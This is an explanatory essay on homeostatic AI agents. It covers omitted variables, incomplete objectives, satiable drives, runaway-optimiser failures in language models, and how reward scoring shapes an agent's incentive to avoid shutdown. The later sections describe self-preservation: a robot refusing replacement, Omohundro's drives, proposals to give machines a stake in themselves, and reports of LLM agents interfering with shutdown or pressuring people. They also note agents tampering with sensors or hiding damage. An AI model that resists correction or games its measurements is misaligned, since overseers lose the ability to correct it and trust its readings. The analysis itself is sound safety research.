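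Most household owners are far more patient than either owner in the example. If clean dishes lose half their value over eight hours, $g$ is about 0.99998, so the robot should certainly go back and recharge. A drive to stay charged would help it make that decision, but not the decision to leave the charger. The decision to leave matters because both robots in the first two rows of the table keep running forever, but one of them never does any work.

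A setpoint at full charge can also be wrong. With $g = 0.9997$, the best charging time for repeated work was 1,219 seconds (about 20 minutes) in the model and 1,170 seconds in simulation. A full charge would have taken 84 minutes, so a robot that waited for one would have wasted time its owner wanted it to spend working.

### When is energy a good measure of useful work?

A robot's energy level is a good proxy for how well it does its task when someone gives it energy in return for the work and it can't get enough any other way. The energy it receives must also depend on the result the owner wants. In Pfeifer and Scheier's terms, the owner should reward short grass, because a robot rewarded for mowing could get its electricity by going over the same lawn all day.

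A robot could stay charged without doing anything useful for its owner if energy is freely available. Wawerla calls a solar-powered robot in the Arctic summer self-sufficient "in the most trivial way", and a kitchen robot with access to an ordinary wall socket is in much the same position. A robot could also avoid useful work by stealing energy, for example by plugging itself in next door, or by living off another robot's work, as one of the Brussels robots did.

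A robot might also get its energy in a way that has nothing to do with its owner. *Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues) describes EcoBot-II, a robot designed to power itself entirely from insects, which microbial fuel cells convert into electricity. Its need for insects would be useful to someone with too many flies, but would not lead it to do other chores, such as washing dishes.

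Sometimes an agent can get its energy from the job. Smithsonian Magazine's *Living Off the Land* discusses gardening robots that could run on the plants they cut. Such a mower would cut grass when its charge was low, but it would stop once fully charged, whether or not the lawn was finished. It might also cut the neighbour's lawn instead if the grass there was longer.

A designer can give the robot a reason to work that doesn't depend on its energy supply. Fujii, Holthaus and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a Miro-E, a small social robot, balance managing its own energy against engaging with its user. Engagement has its own value in that design, so the robot has a reason to leave its charger even when it can recharge freely.

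## What happens when the chosen variables omit something that matters?

A robot can keep its battery charged and do its owner's work while causing harm that none of its regulated variables measure. An *omitted variable* is a quantity that matters to the agent, its users or other people but that the agent does not regulate. The agent's drive stays the same when this quantity goes wrong, so the agent has no direct reason to protect it.

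### A robot that charges too fast

Suppose a robot regulates only its battery charge, which is 40 units below its setpoint. Each step of fast charging adds 20 units but heats the battery by 12 °C. Each step of slow charging adds 10 units without heating it. The battery starts at 40 °C, and temperatures above 60 °C damage it.

Filling the battery earns 40 units of reward at either speed, but discounting makes early reward worth more. With a discount factor of 0.9, two fast steps are worth 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 38, while four slow steps are worth 34.4. The robot therefore charges fast and reaches 64 °C. Its drive is now zero despite the heat, because the drive does not include temperature.

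Suppose the designer adds temperature to the list, with a setpoint of 40 °C. The drive becomes the charge deficit plus the temperature error multiplied by a weight, $w$, so each fast step earns $20 - 12w$. If the battery doesn't cool down in the meantime, the three sensible plans are worth:

| Plan | Final temperature | Charge only | $w$ = 0.05 | $w$ = 0.15 | $w$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fast steps | 64 °C | **38.0** | **36.9** | 34.6 | 15.2 |
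| One fast, two slow | 52 °C | 37.1 | 36.5 | **35.3** | 25.1 |
| Four slow steps | 40 °C | 34.4 | 34.4 | 34.4 | **34.4** |

With a weight of 0.05, the robot regulates its temperature but still damages its battery. It switches to the mixed plan at a weight of about 0.08 and to slow charging at about 0.23. These thresholds depend on how heavily the robot discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.999, any weight above 0.0025 makes it charge slowly.

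### Four kinds of omission

An omission is easiest for an agent to overcome when the omitted variable can harm the agent itself, as battery temperature can, because Ashby's essential variables are linked and harm to one tends to reach the others. A robot that regulated only charge could learn to avoid overheating if the damaged battery lost half its charge on the next step, but not if the damage took months to show.

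Slow wear is harder to learn from. Suppose every fast charge permanently removes 0.02 per cent of the battery's remaining capacity. After 1,000 charges the battery holds only 82 per cent of its original capacity, but a gauge that shows charge as a percentage of current capacity still reads 100 when the battery is full. Even if the robot could predict the loss, it would give it almost no weight, because with a discount factor of 0.9, a loss 100 steps away counts for less than 0.003 per cent of its size. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes variables that could record wear as it happens, including the strain on a robot's actuators and a running total of internal costs.

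Harm to others may never affect the agent. A robot that draws too much current could trip a circuit breaker and thaw the food in someone's freezer, then leave with a full battery. The Possessor that Yoshida and Man trained without coupling let its partner starve because the partner's state did not affect its own.

In the fourth kind of omission, the variable is on the list but its sensor measures something else. A thermometer on the battery's casing might read 45 °C while the cells inside are at 64 °C. The sensor might also drift with age, or someone might tamper with it. If the robot can reach the sensor, it could learn to cool the thermometer instead of the battery.

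*Interoceptive machine framework* adds a random term to its equation for how internal variables change, to account for natural variation and for uncertainty in the agent's estimates. The term can represent sensor noise, which a robot can reduce by averaging several readings. But averaging doesn't correct a constant error, such as a thermometer that always reads 19 degrees too low.

### Why nitrogen can kill without warning

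Human breathing relies on a substitute measurement for oxygen. People need oxygen, but their urge to breathe depends far more on the level of carbon dioxide in their blood than on the level of oxygen. The body also has oxygen sensors, but they have little effect on breathing until oxygen falls far below normal.

The human urge to breathe responds mainly to carbon dioxide rather than oxygen. This works in ordinary air because oxygen usually falls as carbon dioxide rises. When someone holds their breath, the buildup of carbon dioxide soon makes them gasp. But a worker in a tank full of nitrogen takes in no oxygen while still breathing out carbon dioxide as usual, so they may feel no shortage of breath and collapse before noticing any danger.

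The US Chemical Safety Board counted 85 nitrogen asphyxiation incidents in American workplaces between 1992 and 2002, which killed 80 people and injured 50. Our ancestors had no tanks of nitrogen, so natural selection had little chance to correct the problem. Employers can correct it by giving workers monitors that directly measure oxygen, the omitted variable.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

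In these examples, the harm depends on details such as the charger or the gas in the tank. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, looked for conditions under which an incomplete objective always ends badly. Their model makes four main assumptions:

- People care about $L$ attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better.
- Resources are limited, so an agent eventually has to reduce one attribute to increase another.
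- The agent's objective includes only $J$ of the attributes, where $J$ is less than $L$, and more of any included attribute always improves the agent's score.
- The agent keeps going until its score is as high as possible, or rises without limit.

If the agent settles in a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one of these attributes were above its minimum. The agent could then reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an included attribute, and get a higher score, so the state wouldn't be final.

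Omitting an attribute need not be a disaster if its minimum is tolerable. The main theorem adds two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for any utility level, the set of feasible states with at least that utility is compact.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, the agent eventually pushes people's utility below any given level, including where it started. The theorem holds for every choice of included attributes and any method of optimisation.

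Intuitively, trade-offs get worse as the agent repeats them. The first exchange may give people something they badly need in return for something they have plenty of. Later exchanges give them more of what is now plentiful and take away what has become scarce.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. People care about its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four. None can go below zero, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, total utility starts at 16.

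If the objective includes only revenue and engagement and omits diversity and well-being, optimisation helps at first. Utility peaks at 20, when all four attributes reach 5. But the system's score keeps rising as it reduces diversity and well-being, until those two are at zero and revenue and engagement are each at 7.07. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

### Does the theorem apply to satiable drives?

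If a drive is satiable, exceeding its setpoint worsens the agent's score. Once revenue reaches its setpoint, the agent therefore has no reason to sacrifice anything else for more. The table shows what happens if the system regulates revenue and engagement around a setpoint and takes only what it needs from the other two attributes.

| Objective | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Total utility |
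|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| Setpoint of 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Setpoint of 7 | 7 | 1 | 16 |
| Setpoint of 8 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |
| As much as possible | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |

With a setpoint of 5, the system stops at the best possible state. It can never reach a setpoint of 8, so more is better throughout the range it can reach. It therefore behaves exactly like a maximiser, and the theorem's argument applies again. The dirt counter with an unreachable setpoint has the same problem.

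The result for a setpoint of 5 also depends on the system wasting nothing. Its drive would be just as low if diversity and well-being were both zero, which would make total utility 10. A satiable drive removes the incentive to keep taking from the omitted attributes, but it gives the agent no reason to preserve them. The charging robot also had a satiable drive, and it damaged its battery on the way to the setpoint.

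### Does satiation make agents safer?

Beren Millidge argues in *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* that objectives to get enough of something, if designers can make them stable, are likely to be much safer than objectives to maximise it. An agent that can easily get enough has much less reason to seek power, especially if a wide range of states will satisfy it. Most biological needs work this way. People usually want enough food to get on with other things, not as much as possible.

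Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, makes a similar case in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. An agent whose task is to make 100 paperclips can stop at 100, whereas a maximiser would go on forever. Pihlakas also proposes giving agents several needs and penalising the square of each deviation. An agent that is 10 units off in one variable and exactly right in another then has a penalty of 100, while an agent that is 5 units off in both has a penalty of 50. Adding up the plain deviations would give 10 in both cases. Squaring therefore discourages an agent from perfecting one variable while neglecting another.

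These are good reasons to prefer a satiable drive to an insatiable one, but satiation only limits how much the agent takes, without making it account for the harm done in taking it. The charging robot needs only 40 units, but it would choose the fast charger even if that charger caused a blackout across the street.

Needs also recur. A robot that overheats its battery three times a day does so 1,095 times a year, even though its drive returns to zero each time. Pihlakas acknowledges that a need that is bounded at any moment can still be unbounded over time.

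An agent can also try to become more certain of staying at its setpoint. One commenter on Pihlakas's post imagines a lazy AI whose goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. It wouldn't build a fortress around the bin for a tiny gain in certainty, but it could copy its code, delete the part that makes it lazy, and let the copy build the fortress.

The same thing can happen with a battery. Suppose a fully charged robot faces a 1 per cent chance each day of a power cut that would leave it 50 units short. Its expected drive from power cuts is 0.5. If each spare battery it hoards halves the risk, the first lowers its expected drive by 0.25, the second by 0.125 and the tenth by about 0.0005. The benefit shrinks but never reaches zero, so the robot always has a reason to hoard another battery, even when fully charged.

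Pihlakas replies that creating a copy takes resources, that the original agent should be responsible for what the copy does, and that an agent with several needs would eventually find another need more pressing than building walls. Counting the effort of an action does help. If fetching each battery raised the robot's drive by 0.01, it would stop after five. But this penalty covers only the robot's own effort. If the batteries came from the household's smoke alarms, the robot would still take five unless the alarms affected a variable it regulates. Pihlakas presents homeostasis as one necessary property of a safe agent and doesn't expect it to be sufficient.

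### Can agents learn when to stop?

The argument that satiation makes agents safer also depends on agents respecting their setpoints. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, tested whether they do in a small simulated world with 25 usable squares. In the simplest benchmark, an agent scored points for eating, with no penalty for eating too much. In the homeostasis benchmark, it also lost points whenever its food level was too low or too high. Another version added a separate need for drink. The agents could sense their own levels.

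Pihlakas trained three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, with three kinds of neural network each. Each combination had 100 trials of about a million training steps, followed by 100 test episodes of 400 steps. The comparison included an agent that moved at random, an agent with handwritten rules, and GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, which had only one trial per benchmark. These are the average scores when the layout changed between episodes:

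| Benchmark | Random | Best trained agent | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, no upper limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food homeostasis | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink homeostasis | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Sustainable food supply | 9.04 | 4.67 | 1.05 | 0.64 |

When more food was always better, the DQN agents were nearly perfect, but PPO scored only 4.47 to 9.46 and A2C did slightly worse than random. When the agents had to keep food within limits, none of the three algorithms did noticeably better than random. The handwritten rules show that the task was possible. With a fixed layout, the best trained agent improved only to −72.91.

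It is less clear that the agents were too greedy. Two versions of A2C scored exactly −92.75 on food homeostasis with a fixed layout, the same as GPT-4o-mini in its single trial. These agents may never have eaten, since starving from the first step gives the same score every time. The reward may also have made learning harder, because it penalised agents for being outside the limits, and Yoshida et al. had found that rewarding a fall in drive works better. Agents in other studies have learned to regulate food, so the benchmark doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't.

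The last row of the table contains a real omission. Food grew back more slowly when little was left, and not at all once it was gone. The handwritten rules covered finding food and regulating intake but included too little about letting food regrow, and the agent that followed them scored lower than the random agent. The random agent took so long to find its first meal that food had time to spread across the map.

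Averages can also hide rare failures. Pihlakas saw cases in which DQN did well in 95 per cent of trials and failed badly in the other 5 per cent.

### Language models with two needs

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, removed the map and gave language models only text and numbers. They tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku in ten runs of 100 steps per test. At each step, the model saw the current levels and its reward, then chose how much of each resource to consume. In the homeostasis tests, each variable had a target of 100 and changed at random by a few units. Consuming could only raise a variable, so if one was too high, the model had to wait for it to fall.

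Both models mostly succeeded with one variable. With two, they often did well at first and then consumed far too much of one resource. In one run, GPT-4o-mini kept both variables near their targets for about 40 steps, then began to consume too much of the second resource, and that variable finished 227 units too high. In another, it increased its consumption by 5 units at a time until it consumed 325 units in a single step. The second variable was then 10,984 units above its target, while the first was 6 below.

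A separate test had no upper targets. The models could collect up to 10 units per step in total. More of either resource was always useful, but each extra unit was worth less than the one before, so the best plan was to collect both. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its effort for a few steps, then put everything into the first resource from step 11 onwards. It ended with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. Telling the models to balance the two helped, but some runs still failed.

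In *BioBlue: Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that a model that starts to act like a runaway optimiser usually doesn't recover. They prefer to examine individual runs because averages hide when each failure began and which variable went out of control. The paper gives no overall failure rate, so its examples can't show how common these failures are. The two models tested date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

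A lack of memory probably doesn't explain the failures, because they began long before the models' context windows (the amount of text they can take in at once) were full. A later abstract of *BioBlue* suggests that the models increasingly copy the pattern of their recent actions instead of following the original instructions. Why this happens only with more than one objective is still unknown. Pihlakas's *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* proposes training agents and language models with target ranges for some goals and diminishing returns for the rest.

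In the homeostasis tests, the models could regulate one variable but often failed with two, even though they had both variables, both targets and a reward that penalised excess. Adding another variable may therefore not fix every omission, because the agent may fail to regulate the larger set.

### Adding more variables

Still, adding a variable is the obvious remedy for a known hazard or a measurable kind of wear. Adding temperature worked for the charging robot once it had enough weight. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), write that the traditional way to give an AI several objectives is to add a term for each and set their relative weights. They point out that balancing objectives is a basic skill for every animal but remains especially difficult for AI.

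Adding a variable can also create a new omission. A robot that regulates its own temperature might learn to cool itself by parking in front of an open fridge, which would warm the food. The designer would then have to add the food's temperature to the regulated variables.

The designer can back up a misleading sensor with a second one that works differently, just as an oxygen monitor supplements the senses of a worker near nitrogen. A robot could compare its battery gauge with a running total of the current flowing in and out, and ask for a repair when the two differ. Keeping both sensors out of the robot's reach would make tampering harder.

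### Hard limits

Some harms are serious enough that the designer doesn't want the robot to trade them against charge at all. A *hard constraint* forbids certain states, however much reward they would bring. If the charging robot may never exceed 60 °C, its best plan is one fast step followed by two slow ones. This fills the battery and brings the robot to 52 °C, and the designer doesn't have to choose a weight for temperature.

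A designer can also rank the objectives. In a scheme that Pihlakas takes from Vamplew and colleagues, an agent first brings its safety objectives up to a threshold and only then pursues performance. Squared penalties are a softer alternative that allows small violations but penalizes large ones heavily.

Strict priority has its own dangers. A robot that must repair all damage before doing anything else would never work again if it cracked a leg it couldn't mend. Pihlakas warns that an impossible objective can take up all of an agent's attention, because it is always the furthest from being satisfied. An agent with an extreme safety rule might also use unlimited resources to check that it had obeyed the rule. And a constraint protects only what the designer thought to include, so it could not prevent a blackout that nobody had foreseen.

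### Leaving everything else alone

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a broader constraint, under which the agent must leave every attribute outside its objective unchanged. Any gain in its score is then a real gain for people, provided the objective values the included attributes correctly. In practice, it is hard to keep a robot from affecting many things that nobody has listed, such as the household's electricity use, which even slow charging increases.

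Their other suggestion is to keep changing the objective. For each attribute, people can work out how much utility they would gain per unit of resource. At the start of the content example, the gain is 0.5 for revenue and engagement but only about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so an objective that includes revenue and engagement raises utility at first. When all four attributes reach 5, the gain is 0.1 for each, and it is time to stop or change the objective.

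Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly updating the agent's objective keeps improving the outcome if the agent doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. Combining updates with the rule against side effects can lead to the best possible state. But people have to know how much they value each attribute, including those missing from the current objective. Updating therefore helps when an objective is incomplete because a full one would be too long to write down, but not when it omits a hazard that nobody has noticed.

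### Treating the objective as evidence

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. No contract covers everything, but someone hired to charge electric scooters knows not to burn down the garage, even if the contract doesn't mention fire. Law, custom and common sense fill the gaps. The paper argues that AI systems also need some way to fill those gaps.

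*Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, is one attempt to address this problem. The agent treats its stated objective as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. It considers many possible true objectives and favours those that would have made the stated one a sensible choice in those situations. In a new situation, it takes all the likely objectives into account when it plans.

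Suppose the charging robot's designer tested it only with a slow charger, which produces no heat. An objective based only on charge would have worked equally well in those tests whether heat was harmful, harmless or desirable. The designer's choice of that objective is therefore no evidence about whether heat matters, and a robot using a fast charger for the first time should be unsure.

Uncertainty alone may not change the robot's behaviour. If it thinks a degree of heat is equally likely to be worth minus one unit or plus one unit, the two possibilities cancel out and it still charges fast. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their agent plan for the less favourable possibilities. If each degree is worth minus one unit, two fast steps are worth 15.2 and four slow steps are worth 34.4, so a robot that plans this way charges slowly. In their own example, a simulated agent avoided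 lava that its designer hadn't considered when writing the reward.

Like the rule against side effects, this approach can protect something the designer never thought of, but only if the agent can detect it. A robot without a thermometer can't tell that the fast charger is hot. An overly cautious robot would also be useless in a home where things change, because it might refuse to cross a new carpet.

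## Does regulating energy and damage give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off?

If a robot turns out to be regulating the wrong variables, its owner can switch it off and correct the list, as long as the robot doesn't resist. When a robot regulates its energy and damage, its reward can favour staying on, shutting down, or neither, depending on how the program scores a run that ends and on what shutdown does to those variables. The robot may therefore not resist shutdown, even though an animal with the same needs would.

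### Three ways to score a run

Suppose a robot's drive stays at 1 and its discount factor is 0.9. If someone ends the run, the robot receives no further reward, which most programs in effect treat as a reward of zero from then on.

If the reward at each step is minus the robot's current drive, continuing is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −10. Ending is worth 0, so the robot does better if the run ends. If the reward is instead the reduction in drive, a constant drive gives no reward, so continuing and ending are both worth 0. If the designer adds to this reward a bonus of one point for every step the robot stays alive, continuing is worth 10.

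This table gives the value of continuing in that case and two others. Ending is worth 0 throughout.

| Reward for each step | Drive stays at 1 | Drive falls from 1 to 0, then stays there | Drive rises from 0 to 1, then stays there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the drive after the step | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Drive reduction | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Drive reduction plus 1 point | 10 | 11 | 9 |

A cost per step never gives the robot a reason to stay on. This is how an agent can come to prefer a quick death to slow starvation, as some of EVAAA's agents did. Under drive reduction, the answer depends on whether the robot's condition will improve. The expression derived earlier for the total reward is

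$$D_0 - (1-g)\left(D_1 + gD_2 + g^2D_3 + \dots\right)$$

and the second part is a weighted average of all the later drives, because the weights add up to 1. So continuing beats ending whenever the robot is worse off now than it expects to be on average. A robot that is 50 units short of charge and expects an average drive of 20 has 30 points to gain by staying on. Once it has recharged and its drive is zero, it has 20 points to lose. The same robot therefore has a reason to avoid the off switch on its way to the charger and a reason to welcome it afterwards.

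Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it can when behaviour affects how long the run lasts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with two actions. The safe action gives 1 point per step, while the risky one gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the run each time. With their discounting, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Subtracting 3 points from both rewards makes playing safe worth −2 and taking the risk worth −1/3, so the risky action is now better.

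Martin, Everitt and Hutter proved a general result for an idealised agent that knows how its environment works in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They define death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing, and show that the agent treats it as a permanent state with zero reward. The agent therefore avoids certain death if its rewards never fall below zero, and seeks death if they are always negative.

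Programmers have run into the same effect in imitation learning, where an agent works out a reward from an expert's behaviour. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) traces both "survival bias" (prolonging a run) and "termination bias" (ending it early) to the hidden zero reward at the end of a run. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two small tasks that expose these biases. In each, the agent can move between two states until time runs out or go to a third and finish early. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a built-in bias towards finishing early does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task.

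### Yoshida's reward for survival

Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, derived a reward from the agent's chance of staying alive. If the chance of surviving step $t$ is $p_t$, the chance of surviving $T$ steps in a row is the product of these chances, and a logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log(p_0\,p_1 \cdots p_{T-1}) = \log p_0 + \log p_1 + \dots + \log p_{T-1}$$

An agent that receives $\log p_t$ as its reward at each step can therefore use ordinary reinforcement learning to stay alive. A probability is at most 1, so this reward is never above zero.

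The match is exact only when the agent knows what will happen. Otherwise, an agent that maximises the reward is maximising a lower bound on the log of its chance of survival, and it can choose a plan that makes survival less likely. Suppose one plan gives a 20 per cent chance of survival, and another gives either 100 per cent or 1 per cent, depending on a coin toss. The second plan gives a better chance of survival, at 50.5 per cent, but its average log is −2.3 compared with −1.6 for the first, so the agent would choose the first.

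Yoshida tested the reward on a three-by-three grid containing food and poison, which the agent could not tell apart at the start. Its battery lost one unit per step and gained five from each meal. Survival was likeliest at a battery level of 60, and poison halved the chance. With battery level $E$ and no poison, the reward works out as

$$\log p = -\frac{(E-60)^2}{1000}$$

which is minus a squared-deviation drive, and so belongs in the first row of the table. Yet the trained agents kept their batteries near 60, typically ate no poison, and outlived agents that moved at random, which lasted about 25 steps at most. Yoshida (2018) later obtained similar results in environments with visual input.

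Although death ended the run, these agents could not easily gain by dying, because anything that makes death more likely also lowers the reward. Cutting the chance of survival to 1 per cent lowers it by 4.6 points, and certain death lowers it infinitely. An off switch has this effect only if the designer includes it in the survival probability. An agent that stays at a battery level of 50 loses 0.1 points per step, or 2 points in total with Yoshida's discount factor of 0.95. If the survival probability leaves out the switch, the agent avoids that 2-point loss by pressing it. If the designer instead counts pressing it as a 99 per cent chance of death, the agent loses 4.6 points by pressing it and does better to keep away.

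### How later agents score death

Later homeostatic agents mostly use drive reduction and end the run when a variable leaves its range. The four-legged agent that Yoshida and colleagues trained to balance two nutrients had no separate penalty for death. Its drive was the squared distance from the setpoint, and its reward was 100 times the fall in drive. An agent that starved from the setpoint to the edge of the range therefore lost about 100 points before discounting. The remaining loss is much smaller when the agent is already near the edge. At 0.9 units from the setpoint in one nutrient, its drive is 0.81, so it loses only 19 more points by crossing the edge at 1.

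Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, used the same reward for an agent that had to keep finding food that moved among three places. A run could last 2,000 steps, but an agent that found no food would starve in 20. Agents that remembered their recent actions and internal states learned to search and survive, but a simpler agent without that memory did not. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), agents balance hunger, thirst and fatigue in runs of up to 100,000 steps, and even highly competent ones usually die before reaching that limit.

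Other designers penalize death explicitly. *Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors* (2026) subtracts 20 points when an agent's physical fitness or its sense of belonging reaches zero, so social exile counts as a kind of death. A fixed penalty for death keeps an agent running only if continuing carries a smaller total penalty. In the example with a penalty per step, 20 points would be enough to keep a robot running at a drive of 1, where the total for continuing is 10, but not at a drive of 3, where it is 30.

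*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) proposes a more general fix, making the learning algorithm deliberately undervalue whatever follows the end of a run. This is useful when runs end because the agent fell over. But a person pressing the off switch also ends the run, so the agent would learn to avoid both events unless the program distinguishes between them.

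### What does shutdown do to the variables?

Suppose a robot has 80 units of charge and a setpoint of 100, so its drive is 20. Someone presses the off switch, which doesn't affect the battery. The designer could record this event in at least three ways:

- As zero charge, perhaps because the battery gauge reads zero without power. The drive jumps to 100, and the robot loses 80 points.
- As damage. If the drive is a sum and shutdown counts as 100 units of damage, the robot loses 100 points.
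- As nothing at all. The drive stays at 20, and the last step earns no reward.

The robot is in the same physical condition each time. Only the first two records give it a direct reason to avoid the switch.

A fourth possibility arises because most owners switch their robots back on. If the program treats the last reading before shutdown and the first reading afterwards as consecutive steps, the robot is rewarded or punished for any change in its readings while it was off. A night on the charger would earn it 20 points, and it could learn to seek out the switch. If it instead spent the night in a cupboard and drained 5 units of energy, it would lose 5 points.

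The designer also has to decide whether the score keeps running while the machine is off. An article in Inverse describes a thermostat that learns to hold a house at the perfect temperature. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains there that such a system would estimate that it is less likely to achieve its goals if someone turns it off. Suppose the house is 1 degree from its setpoint with the thermostat on and 8 degrees from it with the thermostat off. If the thermostat loses one point per degree at each time step, with a discount factor of 0.9, staying on is worth −10 and shutting down is worth −80. If the program stops counting at shutdown, shutting down is worth 0, so the thermostat has a reason to be off even though the house is just as cold.

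This affects behaviour only if the agent can anticipate shutdown. An agent that learns only by trial and error has to experience a few shutdowns first, and one that has never experienced any may misjudge the risk. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI, an idealised agent that learns about its environment as it acts, becomes increasingly confident that it will survive, whatever the true risk, because all its evidence comes from steps it survived.

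### Omohundro's argument

An agent can have a reason to stay on even if it regulates neither energy nor damage. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that intelligent systems would tend to protect themselves whatever their goals were. In a later post, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. It wins no games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people unplugging it. It also has a reason to avoid damage, to store its data in several places and perhaps to make copies of itself.

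The argument is sound for the chess robot, but it depends on the scoring. Wins only add to the robot's total, so it can't do better by stopping. Martin and colleagues analysed this case, where rewards are non-negative, and proved the opposite for negative rewards. A satiable drive, like that of the robot that needs its charger, is somewhere in between. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* draws on a 2018 proposal by Pihlakas to study whether people could interrupt and correct homeostatic agents.

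The chess robot tries to stay intact only because that helps it win games, and it would give up its own battery if doing so won more. If the robot also regulates an integrity variable, which falls with damage, staying intact becomes a goal in itself.

A dishwashing robot might have 5 points' worth of work left when its owner wants to replace it with a machine that would do 8. If the robot's goal is clean dishes, no matter who washes them, it should accept the replacement and gain 3 points. But if it also regulates its integrity, and shutdown counts as 10 points of damage, then accepting is worth 8 − 10 = −2 points and refusing is worth 5. It should therefore refuse, even though fewer dishes get washed.

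### The case for giving machines a stake in themselves

Some researchers think that machines should value their own condition in this way. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, point out that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals they are. They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have its own "meta-goal of self-preservation". It would then have a reason to care about what it does, and an equivalent of feelings for judging how it is doing.

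Man and Damasio's machines would have to be fragile. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, a metal robot that people keep charged and comfortable has little need to monitor itself. A robot made of soft material full of sensors could detect a cut in its skin and start a repair. Man and Damasio expect such a robot to find its own solutions to dangers it wasn't programmed to handle, and they suspect that advanced human thought developed in the same way.

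Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, built a small version in software. Their neural network classifies handwritten digits, and the digits can raise or lower the network's learning rate, so a mistake can impair its ability to learn. They report that such networks adapt when the correct labels change. This is some evidence that vulnerability can be useful, but the network's only vulnerable part is its learning rate, so we can infer little from it about how a robot would treat its off switch.

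In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh, Damasio and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to models that process text, images and video. They propose giving these models internal variables, such as energy, thermal stress and arousal, that change over time and affect what the model finds rewarding. They suggest that if models and people shared a sensitivity to such variables, safety could emerge and models might be less indifferent to harm. Nobody had yet built such a model, so their evidence comes from human biology and from smaller systems, including the food-sharing agents with coupled drives.

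They also propose a test in which a model has to keep its energy and temperature stable by resting or looking for food, "even when they conflict with external task goals". A model that abandons its user's task to look after itself could therefore get a high score. That makes sense as a measure of self-regulation, but it's an odd thing to reward in a system meant to be safer.

### Does self-concern compete with human oversight?

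Man and Damasio acknowledge that stories about robots often end badly for the people who built them. They think the danger is small provided the robot can also feel what others feel. As the food-sharing experiments showed, vulnerability doesn't produce this empathy by itself, so a designer would have to add it.

Even a robot with empathy might not accept correction. An owner who presses the off switch to fix a faulty list of variables is probably calm and may not know how serious the fault is, so a robot that responds only to the owner's distress has little reason to allow it. In his Science News article, Tom Siegfried notes that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics rank self-protection below protecting and obeying people, and suggests that real robots may need similar precautions. A weighted sum of drives has no such ranking, because a large enough threat to the robot's integrity can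 outweigh anything else.

A reason to avoid shutdown can improve behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) models people who may stop an agent because of what it has done so far. The agent collects more reward if it runs for longer, so it learns to behave in ways that don't make people stop it. For example, a robot vacuum might learn to keep away from sleeping babies, as its owner wants. But an agent could also keep running by hiding the damage it has done or blocking the switch. The incentive helps only if good behaviour is the easiest way to avoid shutdown, which becomes less certain as agents become more capable.

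### Self-preservation in language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have put language-model agents in invented situations where someone is about to shut them down or replace them. Some agents have interfered with the shutdown procedure or tried to pressure the person responsible. Others have complied, and changing the instructions has greatly affected how the agents behaved.

These models were not designed to regulate charge or damage, so an agent evidently doesn't need such variables to act as if it were protecting itself. Leaving energy and damage off the list therefore does not guarantee that an agent will accept shutdown.

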